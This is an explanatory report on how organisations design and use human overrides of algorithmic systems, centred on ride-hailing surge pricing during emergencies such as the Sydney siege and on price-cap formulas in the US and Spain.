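# Human override of algorithmic systems: how it is designed, how it fails and how operators use it

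## What an override is and why automated systems have one

An override is any act or rule that lets something other than an algorithm's output decide the result. Algorithms set prices, score people and steer vehicles, and the organisations that run them often keep a way to cap, change or stop their actions. A judge overrides an algorithm by releasing a defendant despite a high risk score, and an electricity regulator does so when its price ceiling replaces the price the market's software would have set. The operator is the person with the authority or the controls to override the algorithm.

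According to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Lindt Cafe siege, 2014*, a gunman took eighteen people hostage in a café in Sydney's central business district on the morning of 15 December 2014, and three people, including the gunman, died in the 16.5-hour siege. As people hurried to leave the district, requests on the ride-hailing app Uber rose, and its pricing algorithm raised fares to about four times their usual level, as designed. Uber's Sydney branch first defended the increase on Twitter as a way to bring in more drivers. After a public outcry, it switched to free rides out of the district and refunded people who had already paid.

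The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Uber jacked up prices during Sydney hostage crisis* describes a customer who was quoted A$145 to A$185 for a trip to the airport that normally cost A$40 to A$70. In July 2014, Uber had announced that it would cap prices during disasters and emergencies in the United States, but CNN (2014) reported that it was unclear whether a similar policy applied elsewhere. Eight days after the siege began, Curran (2014) published *An Apology*, in which the Sydney team admitted that it had not stopped surge pricing immediately and that this "was the wrong decision". Staff could stop the algorithm, and did, but late. Every override raises the same doubt about whether anyone will use it when events are unlike anything the system's builders had in mind.

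### How surge pricing works

Surge pricing, also called dynamic pricing, is an automatic rise in price when requests exceed supply. Suppose forty people want a standard trip at A$20, but only ten cars are free within a few city blocks. Thirty people, in effect chosen by luck, will go without. The algorithm then applies a multiplier of 2, which raises the price to A$40. Twenty-five people decide to wait or catch a train, and five more drivers come from neighbouring streets, leaving fifteen riders for fifteen cars. If more people had still wanted the trip at A$40, the multiplier would have gone higher. It falls back to 1 as demand drops.

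Those numbers are invented, but *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, gives real ones for a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in New York in March 2015. When the concert ended, people nearby opened the app at up to four times the normal rate. The multiplier moved between 1 and 1.8 for a little over an hour, the number of drivers in the area as much as doubled, and riders waited 2.6 minutes on average. The paper compares this with the early hours of New Year's Day 2015, when a technical fault knocked out surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes. Fares dropped from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate, waits lengthened, and most people who asked for a ride did not get one.

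Two of the three authors worked for Uber, and the evidence covers only two evenings. They also concede that drivers may have come to the concert for the crowd rather than the price, and the New Year fault erased the driver data that would have helped to settle this. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) has a broader basis, a model of the whole market estimated from Uber's data. Compared with a single price level set by Uber for all conditions, surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue. Riders gain 3.57%, while drivers lose 0.98% and Uber's current profits fall by 0.50%.

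That gain is modest, and a market-wide average is a poor guide to a siege, when high fares may turn away the riders who are in danger. But the gain does explain why nobody abolishes the algorithm. Surge pricing is useful most of the time, and switching it off leaves some people without a car.

### One output or the whole system

An operator can override a single output or the algorithm as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where an AI tool reads head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who sees that the tool is wrong about one patient changes that patient's report, which is a case-level override. If the errors form a pattern, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the kinds of case affected. This is a system-level override, in which someone caps, freezes or switches off the algorithm for an area, a market or a period. The European Union's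 AI Act provides for both types in its rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* text lists the ability to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation" and, separately, a "stop" button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

Uber's override in Sydney was system-level but limited to one area. Rides were free for people leaving the central business district, and KQED's *Uber Blasted for 'Surge Pricing' During Sydney Crisis* reports that the company suggested higher rates continued in other parts of the city. Uber now describes much the same tool on its public page about surge, which says its team caps surge in an area during, for example, major emergencies that affect public safety.

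The choice between case-level and system-level overrides depends partly on speed and volume. A radiologist can look at a scan before signing the report, but nobody can look at every fare in a city where prices change continuously and block by block, so an operator who wants to change fares has to change them in bulk. System-level overrides are blunt, because a clinical lead who suspends a tool also takes it away from patients it would have served well. The two levels can inform each other. In Gaube and colleagues' account, the radiologist reports odd outputs upward as well as correcting them, so that a run of case-level overrides becomes evidence for a system-level one.

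### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

People in this field often speak loosely of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the system produces a result if the person does nothing. When a person is in the loop, each output waits for their approval. A system with a person on the loop runs by default, though the person can veto or change an output. An older scale of automation levels places these arrangements on adjacent steps. On one step, the computer acts if the human approves; on the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. An operator who is asleep, confused or out of reach therefore blocks the action in the first arrangement but lets it through in the second.

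Some overrides need nobody at the time. A company can decide in advance that its multiplier will never pass 3, and the limit then holds at four in the morning with the office empty. Baum and Laux count such limits as a form of on-the-loop control, provided that someone can inspect the results and revise the limit later. Their example of a self-driving car contains all three arrangements:

- The car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is in the loop.
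- It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop.
- It brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. A person can only set the braking thresholds beforehand.

Surge pricing in Sydney ran with people on the loop at best. Fares took effect without staff approval, so the higher price stayed in place for as long as staff did not act.

A well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than a gate does. EU data-protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read this as requiring a person in the loop. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" on everything meets that requirement without overseeing anything. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is a risk in both arrangements.

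### Why the emergency is the case the model knows least

A statistical model learns from past examples. The range and mix of situations in those examples is its training distribution, and a situation unlike them is out of distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines new data as out of distribution when the joint probability P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct answers Y differs from the one in the training data.

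This can happen in two ways. In the first, the inputs change but their relation to the right answer doesn't. At nightfall, for example, the pixels are darker, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. In the second, the relation itself changes, and the inputs may look familiar. Sydney was probably closer to the second. (Surge pricing reacts mainly to live counts of riders and drivers, so the idea of a training distribution fits it loosely, but its designers also had a range of situations in mind.) The counts of requests and free cars near the café that morning could have looked like those for the crowd outside Madison Square Garden. The right response was different because people were fleeing a gunman, which the counts didn't show. An alarm that detects only strange inputs might never have gone off.

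Even predictable peaks are scarce in the data. In *Engineering Extreme Event Forecasting at Uber with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Smyl, Shanmugam and Laptev (2017) write that they "only have a handful of NYEs [New Year's Eves] to work with", and that each may involve a different set of riders. They trained one neural network on many cities at once, which greatly improved its accuracy. Pooling cities helps with New Year's Eve because every city has one each year, but it helps much less with a hostage crisis, which most cities have never had.

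The usual way of fitting a model makes this worse. Engineers choose the settings that minimise the average error over past cases, so a kind of day that comes once a year has little effect on the settings, and a kind that has never come has none, however harmful a mistake on such a day would be. An excessive fare on a wet Friday makes a rider pay more or wait, but during an attack it can keep someone in the area who would otherwise have left.

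A model is not always wrong outside its data. The best recent evidence comes from weather forecasting, where record-breaking heat is by definition beyond the local past and is also when people most need a warning. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding by Zhang and colleagues that three AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much. It attributes part of the underestimate to how the test cases were selected. The models forecast something close to the average of the possible outcomes, and on days that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of that average will be too low.

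They then tested four newer AI systems, which forecast a range of possible outcomes, against a leading physics-based system on the weather of 2022. The AI systems forecast heat and cold better at almost every lead time, even when temperatures went far beyond the old records, although their advantage for wind shrank as the records got more extreme. So an operator who knows only that a case is out of distribution has reason to doubt the model's accuracy, but overriding it for that reason alone could replace a good forecast with a worse guess.

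### Bainbridge's ironies

Letting a model handle ordinary days and having a person take over in emergencies, where the model may be least proven, has a flaw that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper was about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are those that arise in abnormal conditions. The operator is left to watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder to do well.

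Operators get worse at taking over a process when they rarely control it by hand, because skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After long enough spent only monitoring, an experienced operator becomes an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Knowledge they seldom use is also harder to recall. They need to know the current state of the process too, and this takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

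People are also poor at monitoring automated systems. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. A more fundamental problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the person cannot check its decisions one by one as they are made. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention,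 may need the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, and only part of it applies to a pricing office. A pricing manager has no manual skill to lose, such as a feel for valves. But a manager who has not been following a city's fares also lacks a current picture, and must find out what is happening there before deciding whether to stop them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps without direct human involvement. It gathers early evidence that people who rely on such systems check less critically and that software developers grow distant from the code they have to review. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from other tasks such as essay writing, but it describes the same mechanism as Bainbridge's paper.

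She thought operators could still be prepared to take over, either by taking manual control for a short period in each shift or by practising on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies rather than set responses. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. People who are not under time pressure, she wrote, "can be impressive problem solvers", so the success of an override depends largely on how many minutes the operator has.

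### What a designer has to decide

The first decision is what the override does, including its fallback, which is whatever determines results while the override is in force. In Sydney the fallback was a free ride, but it could have been the standard fare or a capped multiplier. The New Year's fault in New York suggests that a low price alone may leave most people without a ride.

The trigger is the event, threshold or human decision that starts the override. Uber's trigger in Sydney was in effect a large number of complaints, which could only arrive after people had seen the prices. Relying on complaints lengthens the detection delay, which is the time between the start of an event and the start of the override. A numerical threshold works faster but detects only what its author thought to measure.

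An override also needs someone to use it, unless a rule triggers it automatically. Gaube and colleagues ask whether that person has the permission, skill and willingness to act, and understands the situation well enough. They also ask whether intervening is practical and not too burdensome. A local manager who can override the system may still hesitate if head office will ask about the lost revenue.

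The override also has to end at the right time. If it ends too early, high prices return while people are still trying to get away, and if it stays on too long, drivers have less reason to come. An override is hard to test because it exists partly for events that nobody has seen, but a company can rehearse a flood or a power cut and time how long it takes to reach the one person who can switch off the high prices.

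## Choosing what the override does: caps, freezes, full suspension or a human decision

An operator who overrides a pricing algorithm has to choose how much of it to keep running. A cap lets it set prices up to a ceiling. A freeze holds prices where they stood before the event, and a return to the base price removes the multiplier. Suspension stops the whole service. The operator can also have a person decide each case. Companies and governments have mostly chosen caps, but their cap formulas give very different fares for the same ride.

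### What each option leaves in force

Under a cap, the algorithm keeps calculating multipliers, and the company charges the multiplier or the ceiling, whichever is lower. With a ceiling of 2.8, a quiet suburb stays at 1 and a busier district at 1.6, so fares still draw drivers towards places that are short of cars. But two districts with calculated multipliers of 3 and 5 both show 2.8, and a driver cannot tell from the fare which of them needs cars more. Lowering the ceiling increases the number of districts that show the same multiplier. A cap suits an emergency such as a regional snowstorm, in which the algorithm probably still ranks places correctly but its highest prices are unacceptable.

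A freeze suits a sudden event with a clear starting time. It needs only the prices from that moment, but someone has to decide which moment it was. If an attack begins at 9.45 and staff notice it at 10.15, the fare may already be four times the usual one, and freezing it then would lock in the surge. The software therefore has to store earlier prices so that staff can restore them. A freeze also preserves any local surge at the chosen minute, so a street where a concert had just ended keeps its high fare for hours after the crowd has gone.

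Returning to the base price is the easiest override to explain, because riders know roughly what the trip normally costs. Staff also need no data to set it. But it removes the surge multiplier, which helps match riders with cars, so it suits short events or a company that is ready to pay drivers out of its own funds.

The harm from suspending a system depends on what people can use instead. If a hospital suspends an AI tool that reads head scans, radiologists still read them, but if a ride company suspends service in a flooded district, people there may have no way out. Suspension is the right choice if the journey is more dangerous than staying put, for example because water covers the roads or police have closed them. It may also be right if staff have reason to think the system's map or location data are wrong, because a price cap won't stop the software from sending a car down a washed-out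 road.

Human decisions suit cases that are few, serious and slow, such as a defendant's case before a judge. Suppose a ride company receives 5,000 requests an hour during an evacuation and a dispatcher needs 30 seconds for each. The company would need 42 dispatchers working without a break. People can still handle the exceptions, such as nurses trying to reach a hospital, while a cap applies to everyone else.

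### The cap formulas

In July 2014, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to cap its prices during emergencies. Critics had accused the company of price gouging during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and state law already prohibited the practice. According to Snyder (2014), in *Emergency in New York?*, the cap covers all of Uber's services, from the cheap UberX to the more expensive Uber Black, during any "abnormal disruption of the market". Such disruptions can include severe weather, convulsions of nature, war, military action and anything that leads the governor to declare a state of emergency. Uber could still charge what it liked at ordinary peaks such as New Year's Eve.

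The company adopted a similar policy for the rest of the United States, and Uber's *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters* gives the formula. For each market, Uber takes the preceding two months, excludes the three highest-priced non-emergency days and sets the emergency price from what remains. If *m*₁ is the highest multiplier on the most expensive day, *m*₂ the highest on the next most expensive, and so on, then:

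fare = base fare × the lower of the current multiplier and *m*₄

Uber applied the policy in January 2015, when a blizzard approached the north-eastern states. *Uber caps price hike during blizzard* (Geier, 2015) reports caps of 2.8 times the normal price in New York and 2.9 times in Boston. Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, announced that it would cap fares at double the usual price in every city during the same storm.

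California's general price-gouging law, section 396 of its Penal Code, applies once officials declare an emergency. Sellers of covered goods and services may not charge more than 10% above their price immediately before the declaration, but they can pass on increases in their own costs.

Spain's formula combines a maximum with an average. It comes from Royal Decree-Law 4/2026, which the government approved in February 2026 after complaints about prices during floods in Valencia, wildfires in 2025 and a train accident in Córdoba province. Spanish Ministry of Consumer Affairs' *Spain may limit prices in emergencies to prevent abusive pricing for consumers* sets out the calculation. In an emergency, a price may not exceed the highest price of the 30 calendar days before the emergency began. If that highest price is more than 50% above the average for the same 30 days, the limit is instead the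 average plus 50%. In short:

maximum price = the lower of the 30-day maximum and 1.5 × the 30-day average

The decree also lets a seller charge more than the limit to cover a proven increase in costs, or when the higher price is needed to bring in new supply that eases the shortage, provided that the seller's profit margin does not grow. For strongly seasonal goods and services, the government can use the price from the same period of the previous year, adjusted for inflation. Consumers are entitled to an automatic refund of anything they paid above the limit.

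### One ride under four rules

The example is a trip with a base fare of $20, in a city where an emergency has pushed the multiplier to 5.0. Over the past 60 days, the four highest daily multipliers were 4.0, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8, all on non-emergency days. Over the past 30 days, the maximum was 3.2 and the average was 1.3. The last column is based on the company keeping 20% of the fare, which was Uber's share in its 2014 announcement.

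| Rule | Calculation | Rider pays | Driver receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5.0 × $20 | $100 | $80.00 |
| Uber, 2014 | 2.8 × $20 | $56 | $44.80 |
| Lyft, January 2015 | 2 × $20 | $40 | $32.00 |
| Spain, 2026 | lower of 3.2 × $20 = $64 and 1.5 × 1.3 × $20 = $39 | $39 | $31.20 |
| California, from the base fare | 1.1 × $20 | $22 | $17.60 |

Uber's limit is more than two and a half times California's. Every rule here except the 10% one would have allowed a multiplier of 1.8, the peak at the Madison Square Garden concert.

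All of these formulas can be applied in an unfamiliar emergency without anyone having to understand it, because the limit depends on past prices or on the base fare. But a limit based on past prices varies with what happened in the period it covers. The two months before the January 2015 blizzard included Christmas and New Year's Eve, and dropping three days may not have removed every holiday peak. If the four highest daily multipliers in the example had been 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5, Uber's cap for the same storm would have been $30 instead of $56. Lyft's rule avoids this problem, and a rider can check it without access to the company's records.

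Uber's formula also depends on brief peaks. If a "highest-priced day" means the day with the highest multiplier, ten expensive minutes on the fourth-highest-priced day set the ceiling for an entire emergency. Spain's limit is harder to raise because it uses an average. To raise it from $39 to $42 in the example, a company would have to increase its average multiplier from 1.3 to 1.4 for a whole month, and it would lose customers by doing so.

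Spain's rule lets sellers with volatile prices charge further above their average. A hotel that charged between €90 and €110 all month, with an average of €100, could charge at most €110 in an emergency, or 10% above its average. A ride company with frequent surges can go 50% above its average, because its monthly maximum will nearly always be higher than that. The limit also depends on how the average is calculated. An average multiplier over every minute of the month includes many quiet nights and might come to 1.1, which gives a limit of $33. An average over completed trips gives more weight to busy hours and might come to 1.3, which raises the limit to $39.

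California's figure of $22 holds only if the fare was at its base level just before the declaration. Surge pricing reacts within minutes, but a governor may take hours to sign a declaration. If the multiplier had already reached 5.0 by then, a cap of 10% above the previous price would be $110, which is more than the uncapped fare in the table. A declaration can prevent this by setting an earlier reference date, but officials have to remember to include one. Spain's formula avoids the problem by counting back from the start of the emergency, provided officials agree on when that was.

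### Spain's repeal, and the cap's return

A royal decree-law takes effect at once, but the Spanish Congress must then approve or repeal it. Congress repealed this one on 26 February 2026, sixteen days after the government adopted it (BOE, *Resolución de 26 de febrero de 2026, del Congreso de los Diputados*, 2026). The vote was 172 in favour of keeping the decree, 177 against and one abstention (Congreso de los Diputados, official record of the session, 2026).

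Eight months later, Spain had the kind of emergency the decree was for. On 28 October 2026, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Urda, in Toledo province, on the Madrid-Seville line. BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 32/2026* (2026) puts the toll at 69 dead and more than 100 injured. Travellers needed other ways to reach Andalusia, and no cap was in force. The next day, Anido's *El accidente de Urda dispara los precios del transporte* (2026) reported that prices had doubled for flights to and from the region and for shared rides on BlaBlaCar.

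The government responded on 3 November with a new decree-law. Civio's *El Gobierno aprueba ayudas a las víctimas de Urda* (2026) reports that it restores unchanged the February rule that the parties PP, Vox and Junts had voted down. The decree-law also limits the price of alternatives to the train on the affected routes, but according to *Urda* (2026), from the local news site La Crónica, that limit could not apply until the European Commission had authorised it. The limit was due to expire on 10 November unless ministers extended it. On 18 November, the body that acts for Congress while it is dissolved approved the restored rule, so Spain has its general formula again.

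Accounts differ on how much prices rose after Urda. La Crónica reports the government's contention that fares for alternative transport had risen eight- or ninefold, far more than Anido's doubling. But *La Diputación Permanente da luz verde al mecanismo para limitar el precio* (Bolinches, 2026) reports that the minister Carlos Cuerpo told the same November session that checks on flights, hire cars, chauffeured vehicles and lodging had found no increases. The three accounts may refer to different days or routes, or use different starting prices. A cap based on a reference price will lead to the same disagreement unless companies keep records that an inspector can check. The February decree provided for this by letting the government require companies to tell consumers their average and maximum prices over at least the previous 30 days.

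Spain's government has also tried to put the cap into an ordinary law, the draft law on sustainable consumption. The European Commission's *Preliminary draft law on Sustainable Consumption* (2026) contains the text Spain submitted on 12 June. Its emergency limit uses the February formula, and a separate article regulates dynamic pricing in normal times without banning it. Dynamic pricing counts as a misleading practice if a company sells something for a specific date without first telling the consumer that prices will vary, what the minimum and maximum will be, and how the price develops from the start of sales to the date of delivery.

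This wording suits concert tickets and flights better than a taxi ride that someone needs now. It could still work as a kind of override, because a company that announces a maximum in advance has capped itself even in an emergency. But the draft sets no limit on that maximum, so a cautious company could announce one too high ever to take effect. The draft's prospects are also uncertain. Europa Press' *Medidas económicas aprobadas por el Gobierno antes de las elecciones del 29N* (2026) reports that the government brought the general election forward to 29 November 2026, so a new parliament will have to decide.

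### What a low fare does to the supply of rides

Economists' main objection to a cap is that it makes rides cheap but hard to get. The most cited evidence comes from New Year's Day 2015, when a fault disabled surge pricing in New York for 26 minutes. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko compared requests, completed trips and waiting times before, during and after the fault. The comparison is close to an experiment because a technical failure, not a change in demand, removed the surge multiplier. During the fault, the share of requests that ended in a trip fell to about a quarter.

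The longer waits in such a shortage also reduce the number of trips that the same cars can make. Suppose an average trip takes 15 minutes and the nearest free car is normally 3 minutes away. A driver can then complete 3.3 trips an hour. When nearly every car is busy, the nearest free one may be 12 minutes away, and the driver can complete only 2.2 trips an hour, a third fewer.

However, the fault returned fares to the base price, and most of the formulas above allow higher fares. The multiplier just before the failure was 2.7, so the ceiling of 2.8 that Uber set for New York later that month would not have changed it. Lyft's rule would have cut it to 2, and the Spanish limit in the example would have cut it to 1.95. The study has no data on what happens at those levels, so it does not prove that every cap would leave three-quarters of people stranded.

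The concert is some evidence that a moderate cap does less harm. Many drivers came at a multiplier that three of the four rules permit, although the crowd itself may have attracted them.

Twenty-six minutes is also too short to measure the full effect on drivers. Those on the road that night had probably gone out because they expected high fares, and many may not have noticed the fault before it ended. A three-day cap that drivers know about beforehand gives them time to decide to stay at home. In that respect, the fault probably understates the harm of a long override at the base price.

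Castillo's newer model includes the response of drivers, which the New Year data could not show. He found that riders at all income levels gain from surge pricing, which weakens the common claim that it helps only the rich, at least on ordinary days. But he compared surge pricing with never having it, and an emergency cap removes only the highest multipliers on a few days a year. The total loss from a cap must therefore be a small part of what he calculated, though riders who cannot find a car on those days are still harmed.

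### Whether a cap helps people in danger

The fairness case for a cap starts from public opinion about prices in a crisis. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked people about a hardware shop that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% called it unfair. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, accepted that such opinions count when he announced the 2014 policy, describing it as a balance between the availability of transport and "community expectations of affordability during disasters".

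Public opinion is not the only reason to override surge pricing during an attack. What someone will pay for a ride depends on how much they need it and how much money they have. On an ordinary evening, someone short of money can wait for the fare to fall or take a bus. During an attack, waiting may be dangerous and the buses may have stopped, so who gets a ride depends mainly on wealth. If police have closed the roads, a higher fare cannot bring in more cars and only moves money from frightened riders to drivers and the company.

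Defenders of surge pricing reply that a cap does not add cars. When more people want rides than there are cars, a capped fare usually leaves the rides to whoever is lucky or quick with a phone. An office worker who wants to leave early then has the same chance of getting a car as someone two doors from the gunman, even though the person in danger would gladly have paid more. A higher fare leads the office worker to wait, even if it brings in no more drivers.

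Whether the cap helps depends on how many extra cars the uncapped fare would bring in time and how many of the people in danger could pay it. Suppose 100 people in a district want a car at the capped fare, and 20 of them are in real danger. Thirty cars are available under the cap, and 36 would be available without it.

- If the 30 cars go out by luck, each person has a 30% chance, and about 6 of the 20 get away.
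- Without the cap, the 36 cars go to whoever will pay $100. If 10 of the people in danger do so, surge pricing rescues more of them than the cap.
- If only 4 of them can pay, the cap rescues more.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones during an attack. But the argument about the fare seems to leave out a better option, which is for the app to serve requests first from the streets that police want to clear. In this example, all 20 people could then leave in the 30 cars available at the capped fare. The free rides in Sydney partly did this, since they applied only to trips out of the central business district. Such a rule needs information about where the danger is, which a person may have but the pricing algorithm doesn't.

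New Year's Eve is a poor guide to an attack. The holiday comes at a known time, drivers plan for it, and a rider who cannot get a car waits in the cold but is seldom in danger. An attack comes without warning, and the first hour matters most, so only drivers who are already near can help. Some of them will stay away out of fear whatever the fare, while others will come without being paid. The shortage seen in New York is the evidence most likely to carry over, because a sudden rush of requests at a low price will exceed the number of cars. The size of the shortage, and the effect of a higher fare on it, could be quite different.

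A flood or hurricane resembles the holiday in that drivers have time to respond to higher pay, since forecasters usually see it coming and the disruption can last for days. A strict cap could therefore prevent more rides in a long emergency than in a short one, at least before the water arrives and after it recedes. While the roads are under water, the fare has little effect on how many cars can get through, and a high fare may tempt drivers to try roads they should avoid. The same company could reasonably use a low cap for an attack and a higher cap, or a subsidy, for the evacuation before a storm.

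### Paying drivers more than riders pay

Affordable fares conflict with having enough drivers partly because the same fare determines what the rider pays and what the driver earns. A company can set the two amounts separately. In the worked example, the driver earns $80 from the uncapped fare. Under Uber's cap the rider pays $56, so the company could still pay the driver $80 by giving up its commission and adding $24 of its own money. Under the 10% rule it would have to add $58. Over 10,000 trips, the company would add $240,000 under Uber's cap and $580,000 under the 10% rule.

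In its 2014 policy, Uber promised to donate its 20% commission on surge fares during disasters to the American Red Cross. On a $56 trip, $11.20 goes to disaster relief and $44.80 to the driver. The donation addresses the accusation that Uber profits from disasters, but it gives drivers no extra incentive to work. If Uber had given the $11.20 to the driver instead, the driver would have received the full $56, 25% more, at no extra cost to the rider or Uber.

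Spain's exception for new supply might allow a version of this in which riders pay part of the difference. A company could charge $50 instead of $39, pass the whole increase to drivers and argue that the extra money brought in cars without raising its own margin. But it would have to prove this afterwards and would owe automatic refunds if it failed, so many companies would probably prefer to stay at $39.

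Paying drivers through a multiplier rewards long trips most. At five times the normal rate, a $40 trip to the airport earns an extra $160 before commission, while an $8 trip to the nearest safe railway station earns only an extra $32. Yet the short trip gets someone out of danger and frees the car within minutes. A flat bonus of, say, $40 for each pickup in the affected area makes short trips worth taking, and a driver can make several of them. The company should pay the bonus only for pickups on streets that are safe to enter, so that it doesn't encourage drivers to head towards the danger.

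Even if the company pays drivers more, there will still be a queue, because a capped fare attracts more riders than an uncapped one. The company therefore needs a rule for who goes first. It also needs a budget that the local manager can spend without asking head office for each new sum. A subsidy that costs $240,000 for the first 10,000 trips keeps costing money for as long as the emergency lasts, and people who need cars may not be able to wait for each approval.

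## Suspending surge pricing in an emergency: who decides and how fast

Ride-hailing companies have relied on three triggers for capping or suspending surge pricing: a government declares an emergency, the company's own staff notice one, or a public control room calls the company. In the cases with usable times, the override came about 40 to 75 minutes after the event began.

### Waiting for an official declaration

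With an emergency declaration, the company does not have to judge for itself whether there is an emergency. The declaration has a date, a defined area and legal force, and the suspension starts when a governor or another official signs it. This can be early enough for a storm, because forecasters see it coming and officials can sign before snow falls.

On 21 January 2016, with a blizzard due that weekend, Pennsylvania, Maryland, Virginia and Washington, DC had declared emergencies, but New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, had issued only a travel warning. According to Hawkins, in *Uber will only cap surge pricing during the blizzard*, Uber said it would cap UberX at 3.5 times the normal fare and Uber Black at 2.8 times if the state declared an emergency or if the attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, advised that the storm had triggered his 2014 agreement with the company. Schneiderman's office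 said only that it was open to doing so. Earlier that day, it had warned businesses against overcharging in the storm, and its list of essential goods and services included transport.

Uber had worked out the price ceiling and the storm was forecast, but the cap would apply only if the snow counted as an "abnormal disruption of the market" under the agreement. Uber left that decision to the attorney general, and no official had yet made it. Officials had some reason to hesitate, since the January forecast was for 6 to 12 inches of snow in the city and up to two feet in other areas. Lyft relied on officials even more, because its rule was to disable its version of surge pricing when they declared a state of emergency.

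Governments seldom declare an emergency in the first hour after an attack or rail failure. A declaration mainly frees money, staff and legal powers for a response that will last days or weeks, and police and ambulance crews don't need one to go to the scene. Officials also have to find out what has happened before they sign anything. After the London Bridge attack in June 2017, the Metropolitan Police took 20 minutes from the first emergency call to post an advisory on Twitter and nearly six hours to publish a statement on its website, according to the times in Snopes (2017). A rail failure threatens few lives and may be over before officials can draft a declaration, so a government may never issue one.

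The law that the declaration relies on may also not be in force. Spain had no general price cap when the Urda train crash happened, and ministers took six days to restore one.

### Airbnb and the Los Angeles wildfires

On 7 January 2025, the first day of the Los Angeles wildfires, the governor and the chair of the county's board of supervisors proclaimed a state of emergency, but prices still rose. Los Angeles County DCBA's *Report on Price Gouging and Worker Protections* (2025) explains that this triggered state and local price-gouging rules, and that news outlets reported widespread violations in the following days. California's 10% limit on price increases covers rental housing.

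Tens of thousands of people had lost or fled their homes, and many looked for somewhere to stay on Airbnb, the home-rental platform, where demand was very high. Airbnb offers hosts an optional tool called Smart Pricing, which automatically adjusts a listing's nightly price as demand changes.

Airbnb announced its override on Wednesday 15 January, eight days after the declaration. Skift's *Airbnb Cracks Down on Price Gouging During LA Fires* (2025) reports that hosts in Los Angeles and Ventura counties who tried to raise a price more than 10% above its pre-fire level would get an error message. Airbnb also told hosts it might roll prices back. Guesty for Hosts' *Calendar updates fails for Los Angeles, and Ventura county for Airbnb* (2025), a notice to hosts who manage listings through other software, gives the price at 23:59 on 6 January as an example of what a listing might return to. Airbnb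 evidently had those earlier prices, so it could have calculated a 10% ceiling for each listing on the day of the declaration.

Airbnb also disabled Smart Pricing in the two counties. Stempel (2025) reports the city's allegation that illegal increases took place before then, but does not say when Airbnb disabled the tool. One host's account suggests how the tool could raise a price above the limit without anyone intending it. Capital & Main's *Did Some Airbnb Hosts Raise Rents Too High After L.A. Fires?* describes a three-bedroom guest suite in Pasadena that cost $100 a night on 4 January and $149 on 17 January. The host said he always used Smart Pricing. The data cover only those two days, so the higher price may date from before the block.

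Those figures come from Better Neighbors LA, a coalition of housing activists and labour groups, which counted more than 3,200 cases of illegal increases across the county. Airbnb called the analysis inaccurate but did not supply price data to refute it when Capital & Main asked. One of the coalition's unions gives money to Capital & Main, which is another reason to treat the count as a claim from one side.

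Los Angeles sued Airbnb in July 2025. *LA City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Files Lawsuit Against Airbnb* (2025) alleges illegal price increases on at least 2,000 properties in the city and possibly more than 3,000. The City Attorney's office now puts the number at 2,600 or more. It wants an injunction, restitution for renters and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court found one violation for each of 2,600 properties, the maximum penalty would be $6.5 million, which is small compared with Airbnb's 2024 revenue of $11.1 billion. The total could be much higher if the court counted each booking as a violation. The city also accuses Airbnb of misleading renters about "verified" hosts and addresses.

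Airbnb disputes the allegations, arguing mainly that hosts set the prices. At a hearing on 22 June 2026, its lawyer argued that no case law requires the company to "police" prices that hosts set with an "optional" tool (Varona, 2026, *Airbnb Seeks Toss Of Calif.'s Wildfire Price-Gouging Suit*). The company can also point to praise from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who said in January 2025 that "they're doing the right thing" (LAist, *LA sues Airbnb, accusing rental platform of price gouging after January fires*).

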